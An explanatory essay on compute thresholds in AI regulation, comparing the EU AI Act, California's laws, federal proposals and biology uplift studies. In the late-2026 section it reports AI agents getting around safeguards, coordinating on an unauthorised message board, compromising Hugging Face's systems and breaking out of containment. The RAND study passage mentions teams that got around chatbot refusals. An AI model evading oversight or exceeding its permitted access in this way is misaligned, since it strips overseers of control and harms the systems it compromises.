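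Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User counts are easy to check and identify the platforms where harm would affect the most people, though a large count does not prove that a platform is harmful.

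Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a similar two-stage system, in which regulators monitor and test every model above the threshold but impose restrictions based only on the results. This would answer an objection from the investor Ben Horowitz, who asks in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* what would happen if curing cancer required a model of 10^26 operations. The developer could build that model but would have to test it.

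The idea of a filter does not clearly favour a high threshold, though. A threshold that is too low puts some harmless models through unnecessary tests, while one that is too high means nobody has to examine a dangerous model. If the first stage costs little, missing a dangerous model is much worse than testing a harmless one, so a cautious regulator would choose a low number. A threshold above every deployed system makes more sense when examination is expensive, or when the regulator has only enough experts to examine a handful of models a year.

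Heim and Koessler are generally reluctant to use compute alone to determine which safeguards a company must adopt, but they would accept this where the threshold is so high that the rule affects only a few rich companies. Their example is a requirement that the largest providers of computing power verify their customers' identities.

### Three tiers of models

Heim and Koessler divide general-purpose models into three tiers by their distance from the frontier. The table gives their 2024 ranges, and the last column shows each range multiplied by ten so that the largest known training run, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, falls in the middle tier.

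| Tier | Range in 2024 | Reason to include these models | Equivalent range in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26–10^27 | They may have unprecedented capabilities that are hard to predict | 10^27–10^28 |
| At the frontier | 10^25–10^26 | They may show warning signs, and governments may want to verify developers' claims | 10^26–10^27 |
| Below the frontier | 10^24–10^25 | Their full capabilities are still uncertain, so including them adds a margin of safety | 10^25–10^26 |

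Heim and Koessler call models above the frontier the most important ones to include at any time. These models are the most likely to be risky, and studying them gives a government early warning of what other developers will soon be able to build. But a threshold of 10^25 covers those models too, so their importance is not a reason to exempt the others. An argument for exempting existing models has to depend on the burden of regulating them and on evidence that they are safe. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a threshold above the frontier might miss risky models, while one below it is the most likely to burden harmless ones. They do not say that 10^26 was a better choice than 10^25.

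The equivalent ranges also show how much a fixed threshold's position can change. In 2024 the 10^26 threshold was at the bottom of the highest tier. By late 2026 it was at the bottom of the middle tier, where the EU's threshold had been in 2024.

### The link to catastrophic and existential risk

Advocates of a high threshold usually worry about much larger harms than biased or inaccurate answers. Pistillo and colleagues write that thresholds of 10^26 or 10^27 operations would target future systems that pose greater risks, potentially including catastrophic and existential ones. They considered a threshold below the frontier unwarranted at the time because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. The 10^27 figure comes from a proposal they cite.

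The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, supported SB 1047 for similar reasons. There is no easy way to tell which models are capable enough to endanger humanity, and the institute's executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, told reporters in 2024 that the number of operations was "by general consensus" the best measure available. He accepted that it was fair to criticize compute thresholds for not capturing exactly what regulators want, but argued that an imperfect measure is better than doing nothing while AI systems grow more capable.

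Aguirre probably overstated the consensus. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts how much they agreed with 98 statements about such thresholds. The experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold for different purposes, but were divided about the role of training compute.

The argument that connects compute to extinction extrapolates from a past trend. More compute has so far produced more capable models, and a sufficiently capable one might help someone start a pandemic or might escape human control. Existing models appeared unable to do either, so any such danger would come from larger ones. None of these advocates calculates how much compute it would take. Anderljung and colleagues mention 10^26 operations as a figure that would exceed the training compute of any model up to 2023. A California State Senate press release for SB 1047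 likewise describes systems at the threshold as "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today".

The number therefore marks the limit of people's experience at the time, and nobody derived it from an estimate of where catastrophe becomes possible. Looking closely at each model that goes beyond what people have tested is a reasonable precaution if a mistake could be irreversible. But the choice of number provides no evidence about whether models become dangerous at 10^28 operations or already did below 10^26.

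### What a regulator at 10^26 has to believe

Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator choosing a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 should do so because it believes that no current model has concerning capabilities, even after post-training. This condition applies to the finished product, such as ChatGPT, rather than the raw pre-trained model, because people use the finished product.

Wiener makes roughly this claim in his letter. The evidence for it came largely from developers' own tests, and Heim and Koessler describe some weaknesses of such tests. It is hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because slightly rewording a request can greatly change the answer. A company can also choose which tests to run. Heim and Koessler mention possible warning signs of some dangerous capabilities in models at the 2024 frontier. The claim was defensible then, but it was a judgment based on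 incomplete tests.

It also has to remain true as methods improve. Developers and users can keep finding better ways to train, prompt and equip a model that already exists, so a model that is safe today may become dangerous without another large training run. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for this with a safety buffer of about one order of magnitude. In symbols:

T = D / k

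The threshold should be the amount of pre-training compute at which models become dangerous with today's post-training methods, divided by the gain that the regulator expects from future methods, expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. Suppose models become dangerous at 10^26 operations and future methods will be worth a tenfold increase. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then eventually become dangerous, so the threshold should be 10^25. Pistillo and colleagues put the gain from existing methods at 5 to 30 times. A future gain of 30 times would lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24.

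The buffer makes a high threshold harder to justify. A regulator that wants a tenfold buffer must believe that, with current methods, danger begins at about 10^27 if it chooses a threshold of 10^26, or at about 10^28 if it chooses 10^27. Counting post-training compute towards the threshold, as California does, only partly solves the problem, because post-training can improve a model far more than its small share of the compute suggests.

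Heim and Koessler think post-training is unlikely to let a model catch up with others that used hundreds or thousands of times more pre-training compute, and some techniques work better on larger models. If the gains are limited in this way, a buffer of one order of magnitude may be enough, but it would still have lowered a threshold of 10^26 operations to 10^25, the level of models on the market in 2024.

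Open-weight models raise a similar problem, since someone else can continue training a model released just below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a blanket exemption for models below the threshold, but they also suggest minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models trained with 10 to 100 times less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, those requirements would begin somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25.

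### A fixed level of danger or a moving frontier

While 10^26 was above every deployed model, its supporters did not need to decide whether it marked a fixed level of danger or a moving frontier. A fixed level would be the point at which models might become able to cause catastrophic harm, while a moving frontier would stay just beyond the largest models so far. The difference matters once a model crosses the threshold, as Grok 3 did in February 2025, because regulators would keep a fixed threshold where it is but raise a moving one.

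If the threshold represents a fixed level of danger, the law is meant to apply when a model crosses it. The developer must then carry out its duties, and the threshold should not rise just because several companies have built such models. Wiener's defence of SB 1047 fits this view, because he justified the exemption by what tests had found in existing models. Evidence can still change the number. Pistillo and colleagues would let regulators raise or abolish a threshold if models at that level prove safe or if society develops adequate defences. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower it.

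Belfield states the moving-frontier view most clearly. He defines frontier training runs as those that are larger than any before them and could threaten security, and says that the 10^26 threshold is "intended to rise over time" so that it affects only a few systems. He cites a projection that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations, two thousand times the California threshold. If that happened and the threshold stayed at 10^26, the law would cover many models far behind the leading ones.

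A moving threshold lets a small regulator always concentrate on the newest and least understood models, but older models lose their coverage without anyone having shown that they are safe. A supporter could reply that millions of people will have used those models by then, and that any serious danger would have become apparent. This is plausible for accidents in ordinary use but less convincing for deliberate misuse, because criminals may need time to learn what a model can do, and better tools may make an old model more dangerous than it was at release.

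Anderljung and colleagues discuss an option that combines parts of both views. The law would cover only models more capable than the best ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and the threshold would move only when testing had cleared the models below it. They also suggest a similar safety standard, under which a developer would avoid training a model with more than a certain multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, after allowing for better algorithms. Both ideas require someone to decide that a model is safe enough to serve as the baseline, a judgment that a simple compute threshold was meant to postpone.

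Heim and Koessler's position is also mixed. They raise the possibility of tying a threshold automatically to the largest existing model, but say regulators should still be able to adjust it as they learn more about risk. If the threshold is meant to detect when models reach a certain level of risk, they expect it to rise as understanding improves. Regulators would then raise it because of what they had learned about the models, not simply because the frontier had moved.

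The FRONTIER Act combines the two readings less well. Its aim of covering the models that present catastrophic risk suggests a fixed level of danger, but officials can raise the threshold and not lower it, which suits a moving frontier.

### What this means for 10^27 in late 2026

If the threshold is meant to stay above every deployed system, 10^26 has been out of date since early 2025, and 10^27 is the obvious replacement. But 10^27 is only twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, while 10^26 was five times that of GPT-4 in October 2023. Restoring the fivefold margin would require a threshold of 2.5 × 10^27.

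The growth of the frontier since 2023 is irrelevant to someone who wants the threshold to mark a level of danger. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt models such as Grok 3 and Grok 4 from duties that now apply to them in California. To justify that, a regulator would need good evidence that models between 10^26 and 10^27 cannot cause catastrophic harm, even after future improvements in post-training. In Heim and Koessler's terms, the regulator would have to believe this about the models of 2026, just as a regulator choosing 10^26 had to believe it about the models of 2024.

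That is now much harder to believe. In September 2026 OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's own "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Reports had also described OpenAI agents getting around safeguards, coordinating through an unauthorised message board and compromising the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement to pace frontier AI* (California State Senate), Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws called this behaviour alarming and "a warning shot", and asked the leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Two years earlier, Wiener had defended 10^26 by saying that tests of existing models had been reassuring.

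Published compute estimates do not establish whether Astra's training took more or less than 10^27 operations. If it took less, a 10^27 threshold would exempt a model that its own developer considers critically capable. If it took more, 10^27 is no longer above every deployed system, and the threshold would have to be even higher under the moving-frontier view.

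## The case that a high threshold leaves current models unregulated

By design, a threshold above every deployed system exempts the models people already use. No publicly known model met Executive Order 14110's general trigger when President Biden signed it, so OpenAI did not have to tell the government how it had tested GPT-4 or how it protected the weights, and its rivals had no such duty for the models they were selling.

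The gap was smaller than it may seem because the order also covered planned training runs and had parts with no compute threshold. Those parts directed or encouraged federal agencies to use existing law against fraud, discrimination and invasions of privacy involving AI, but did not require developers to test their general-purpose models.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that if no deployed model meets the criteria, policymakers are worrying about what future models might do rather than auditing the harm that current ones cause. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacks nuance about the function thresholds can and should have. In their view, most requirements in a full set of AI rules should not depend on training compute, and other regulation can partly address the risks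 from smaller models.

People who complain that current models escape regulation make three separate claims:

- Models already on sale do harm, for example through fraud, discrimination or damage to their users' mental health.
- The best existing models may already have dangerous capabilities, so governments should check what developers say about them.
- Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so the law should start well below the frontier to leave a margin of safety.

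### Harm from models already in use

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a critique of large language models two years earlier, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the production of large amounts of synthetic media. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and make clear when content is machine-made. No compute threshold was in force yet, but the same argument applies to a threshold that exempts every deployed model.

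Harm of this kind has little to do with training compute. A tool that ranks job applicants can discriminate whether it runs on a frontier model or on one a thousand times smaller, and a scammer can imitate someone's voice with a small specialised model. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would make more developers report on catastrophic risk, but it would not require anyone to test a hiring tool or protect people from voice scams. These critics object to the law's priority on catastrophic harms, so a lower threshold would not satisfy them.

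### Governor Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom made part of this argument in his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting, relied on it for critical decisions or given it sensitive data.

He also objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered. This was a prediction, as he named no such model in the message.

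The objection that small models may be dangerous is a reason for the law to cover more models, while the objection that strict standards are wasted on basic functions is a reason to cover fewer uses of large ones. A law based on how people use AI could address both objections in fields such as hiring or medicine. It would do much less to stop someone from using a small model to help design a pathogen, because that person will not declare the use to a regulator.

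Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, whose lighter duties address his complaint about strict standards but not his warning about smaller models.

### Laws that apply to models of any size

A supporter of a high threshold can reply that general law already covers current models. Fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster uses, and employers may not use algorithms to discriminate. This reply has some force in the United States, where the government and private plaintiffs have brought cases under general law that did not depend on how much compute was used. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, announced a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In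 May 2025 a federal judge in California let older job applicants pursue a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

However, these laws mostly work after someone has suffered harm, and only if the victim learns that a model played a part and can find someone to sue. A rejected applicant rarely knows how an employer's software ranked her. A fraudster may live abroad, and it is unclear whether the developer of the model that wrote his messages is liable to the victim. Enforcement also depends on who is in government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a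 practice harms a protected group without proven intent to discriminate. Disparate impact is the most natural legal argument against a biased algorithm, and private plaintiffs can still use it.

The reply is therefore fairly strong where a company has injured someone who can identify the company responsible. It is weaker for fraud and hidden discrimination, and nearly useless for a catastrophe, since no defendant could pay for the damage.

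European law looks stronger as written. Data-protection law restricts important decisions about people made solely by computers. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. The AI Act adds rules based on how a system is used. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* explains that a system can be "high-risk" because it is part of a regulated product, or because its intended purpose falls into one of eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

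These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The same legislation bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, starting in December 2026. That ban addresses a harm that existing models cause, and it has no compute threshold. But a European who suspects that a hiring tool has discriminated against her must still rely on older laws, much as an American does.

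### How the EU covers general-purpose models

Rules based on intended purpose fit general-purpose models badly, since such a model has no single purpose. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, large models such as those behind ChatGPT emerged while lawmakers were still working on the AI Act, so lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for the models themselves. These rules, the main alternative to the American approach, attach some duties to every general-purpose model and more to the most advanced ones.

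| Tier | How a model qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Can perform a wide range of tasks; training compute above 10^23 is an indicator | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25, or designated by the Commission | All of the above; notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; ensure cybersecurity |

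The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, partly in response to companies' complaints about the burden of the Act, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Some models above the threshold are excluded, such as those that can only transcribe speech, and some below it can be included. GPT-3, from 2020, used about three times the threshold, so the basic duties apply to models trained with far less compute than frontier models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

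A model that meets the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold is fixed. By late 2026, a model trained with 10^25 operations had used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, yet the law still presumed that it was as capable as the best. The presumption is probably wrong for many such models, but the developer has to prove it.

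The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51* confirms that the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This addresses Newsom's warning about smaller models better than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act does, since neither lets officials cover models below 10^26 operations. But someone has to notice the dangerous model first, and developers of models below 10^25 have no duty to run the safety tests that might reveal the danger.

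These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### Pressure to raise the EU's threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

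France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission was then planning to brief member states on an update in September. By the following April, it still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

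In an outside study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, recommended a threshold of 10^26 (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and were less concerned about missing a few others because the Commission can designate those individually. They also expected smaller models to gain abilities that at first only frontier models had, but would lower the threshold for that reason only if other regulatory tools had failed.

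When the study came out in October 2025, the largest models had already reached 10^26 operations. Raising the EU threshold to that level would have kept the heavier duties for those models and removed the presumption for models the size of GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B. These smaller models would still have been subject to the EU's basic duties, whereas SB 53 does not apply at all to models below its threshold.

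The EU's threshold was still 10^25 operations in late November 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed a change. Its scientific panel, which began work in June, met on 23 November to plan its first projects. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control among the subjects, but not the threshold. If the Commission adopted a delegated act in December to change the threshold, Parliament and the member states would normally have three months to object.

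### Checking what developers say

Other critics care most about the leading models of the day. Heim and Koessler raised this concern, which in 2024 favoured a threshold of 10^25. The objection that such a threshold would burden companies is weak, because few had built models that large, most of those were rich, and they could easily have described tests they had already run. With a threshold of 10^25, the executive order could have given the government OpenAI's test results for GPT-4.

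Now that California's law covers some of the leading models, the remaining complaint is that nobody checks what their developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to European leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed it. The signatories argue that the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities in 2026, while even the EU's most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these reports, including test results and compute use. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

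Regulators need to check reported compute because a developer near the threshold has a reason to underreport it. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two estimates, one based on the chips and their running time and the other on parameters and data. The two usually agree to within a factor of two. Regulators would also investigate any model that performed unusually well for its reported compute. These checks could expose a developer that had hidden most of a training run, but they could not establish whether a model had used slightly more or less than 10^25 operations.

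After several incidents in which models broke out of containment, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how often this had happened, whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, says that regulators should focus on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. A threshold of 10^26 operations could support that approach just as well as one of 10^25, provided that no developer reaches the frontier with less than 10^26.

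### A margin of safety below the frontier

The most demanding proposals would regulate or prohibit models well before they reach a scale that anyone has shown to be dangerous. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that license developers. A company would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit plans for reducing the model's risks and shutting it down. Cloud companies and data centres would need a separate licence above 10^17 operations per second and would have to verify their customers' identities. Developers who built applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, but would get it automatically if they added no significant capability.

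The hardware threshold is a thousandth of the one in Executive Order 14110. A cluster at this lower threshold would have to run at full speed for more than three years to reach 10^25 operations, so the regulator would know about many computers too slow to train such a model in a reasonable time. ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in models of any size, such as escaping from a designated environment or improving other AI systems. These bans address dangerous small models more directly than a lower threshold would, but the regulator would still have to find out which models have these capabilities. The plan gives no reason for choosing 10^25, which is also the EU's figure.

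*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), also mentions 10^25 as a possible initial ceiling. The co-authors, who include Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, want governments to be able to halt training above a certain amount of compute. They prefer limiting compute to relying on tests for dangerous capabilities, because such tests cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Regulators would still use tests to adjust the threshold if a model reached a given level of general ability with less compute than the previous best, and would leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

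*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), would go much further. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could continue to use existing models. The agreement aims to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely, which might take decades.

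One reason they give for these numbers is that nobody knows how much compute would produce dangerous capabilities, and a limit set too high could do enormous harm. They also note that some models not far behind the frontier were trained with only slightly more than 10^24 operations, and they estimate about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By the time governments had agreed on a treaty, better algorithms and data would let developers build more capable models with 10^24 operations than they can today.

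For the same reason, the agreement would restrict research that could make AI more capable without larger training runs. It would also forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At the working speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. The chip limit would therefore make the ban hard to break in secret, although small clusters could still pass the monitoring threshold within weeks.

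This case depends on how likely catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. A reader who shares their estimate of the danger could reasonably accept these drawbacks, but not one who thinks extinction is far less likely. Uncertainty about where danger begins would also support a threshold of 10^23 as well as 10^24, so it is not a reason to choose 10^24 in particular.

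### What a low threshold would cost small developers

The usual objection to proposals like these is that they burden small developers, but the strength of that objection depends on where the threshold is set. The table below gives the cost of renting chips for a training run at each level, using the same speed and price assumptions as the earlier table for 10^26 and 10^27.

| Training compute | Rule or proposal | H100-hours | Rental cost |
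|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring under MIRI's draft | 6,900 | $12,500–$21,000 |
| 10^23 | EU indicator for general-purpose models | 69,000 | $125,000–$208,000 |
| 10^24 | Ban under MIRI's draft | 690,000 | $1.25–$2.1 million |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk; ControlAI's training licence | 6.9 million | $12.5–$21 million |

Under a threshold of 10^22 operations, a university laboratory with $21,000 to spend on chips would need official approval for its experiment. A developer at 10^25 has spent at least $12 million on the final run alone and can probably afford to test the model, though France and Germany evidently consider the EU's duties at that level heavy for local firms. Erben and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that a threshold set too low could hold back smaller developers and research institutions and leave regulators with more models than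 they can assess.

The burden also depends on what the law requires. The EU's duties at 10^23 are mostly paperwork, and the expensive evaluations begin at 10^25. American legislators could similarly require developers to report test results for models above 10^25 and reserve audits for models above 10^26. None of the state laws or federal bills described earlier varies its duties by compute in this way.

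## Were models below 10^26 already dangerous?

A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts every model below it. The exemption is safe only if none of those models can help to cause a catastrophe, which is what supporters of the threshold believed about the models on sale in 2023 and 2024. Both sides cite evidence, but it varies a lot in strength:

- A precautionary classification is a developer's decision to treat a model as dangerous because it cannot show that the model is safe.
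- A measured capability is a test result, such as how many beginners complete a laboratory task with a model's help.
- Realised harm is damage that a model has done or has helped someone to do.

Capability tests need a point of comparison, because much dangerous information is already public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises governments and companies to measure any increase in risk against a suitable base case. In most biology studies, the base case is a person with ordinary internet access, and researchers call the extra help a model provides "uplift".

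When a study doesn't report how much compute was used to train its models, their release dates can show whether they were likely below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI lists no model above that threshold before Grok 3 in February 2025, so as far as outsiders can tell, all models released earlier were below it.

### Biology studies with the models of 2023

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 helps people find the information needed to make a biological weapon. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. The biologists assigned GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. In sessions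 of up to five hours, everyone wrote answers to five tasks covering the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Outside specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On average, the biologists scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher on accuracy with GPT-4, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8, a level it chose as a sign of increased concern. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists without it.

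*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, tested whole plans instead of separate answers. It used two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Experts in biology and security then rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

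Plans made with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and those made without one 3.52. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, so if the chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. None of the plans counted as satisfactory. The highest score, 5.24, went to one of three extra teams, whose members were skilled at getting around a chatbot's refusals. But Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, and fewer experts scored its plan.

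These results are consistent with State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 claim that existing models could not cause critical harm, but they support it only weakly. OpenAI says its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects, and RAND's main comparison was between eight teams and four. One of the RAND chatbots refused many detailed questions, so its result reflects its safeguards as well as its capability. Neither study included laboratory work, which might have shown that the models were less useful than the written tasks suggested, or that they helped with problems that do not arise in written tasks. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that because of such limitations, the two studies should guide future research and not be treated as definitive.

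### A laboratory trial with the models of mid-2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with the laboratory work itself. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended four-hour sessions five days a week. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy substituted for a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

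The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Other results favoured the group with AI models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to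 2.62 times.

This was partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Belief in AI's usefulness fell during the trial among people with access to it and rose among those without.

The trial was too small for its main question because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, although funders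 had no authority over the design.

The participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. It is hard to draw conclusions about the 10^26 threshold from this mix of models. Epoch AI estimates 5.0 × 10^25 operations for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, while Claude Opus 4 could be on either side of the threshold. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have no published figure. Participants could not use Grok 3, which was almost certainly above 10^26.

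The trial therefore cannot show what difference crossing the threshold makes, but it provides some evidence about the models below it. If free use of all these models gave beginners only modest help, those below 10^26 probably gave no more on their own. This supports the high threshold better than the 2024 studies do, because the models were stronger and the participants did real laboratory work. It still offers only limited reassurance to a regulator worried about epidemics, since the trial could not rule out a more than twofold effect on a typical task. The trial also covered only beginners. A trained biologist would notice more of the models' mistakes and so might benefit more from using the models.

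### Developers' precautions in 2025

In May 2025, before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. These included tighter security against theft of the weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model was capable enough to require these safeguards but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

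OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. In August it gave GPT-5 the same classification on the same grounds.

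None of these decisions clearly concerns a model below 10^26. The probable range for Claude Opus 4 spans the threshold, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list does not include ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 is the best candidate, since Epoch AI estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. However, Epoch AI gives this estimate its least certain label, and the true number would need to be only about 50% higher to reach the threshold.

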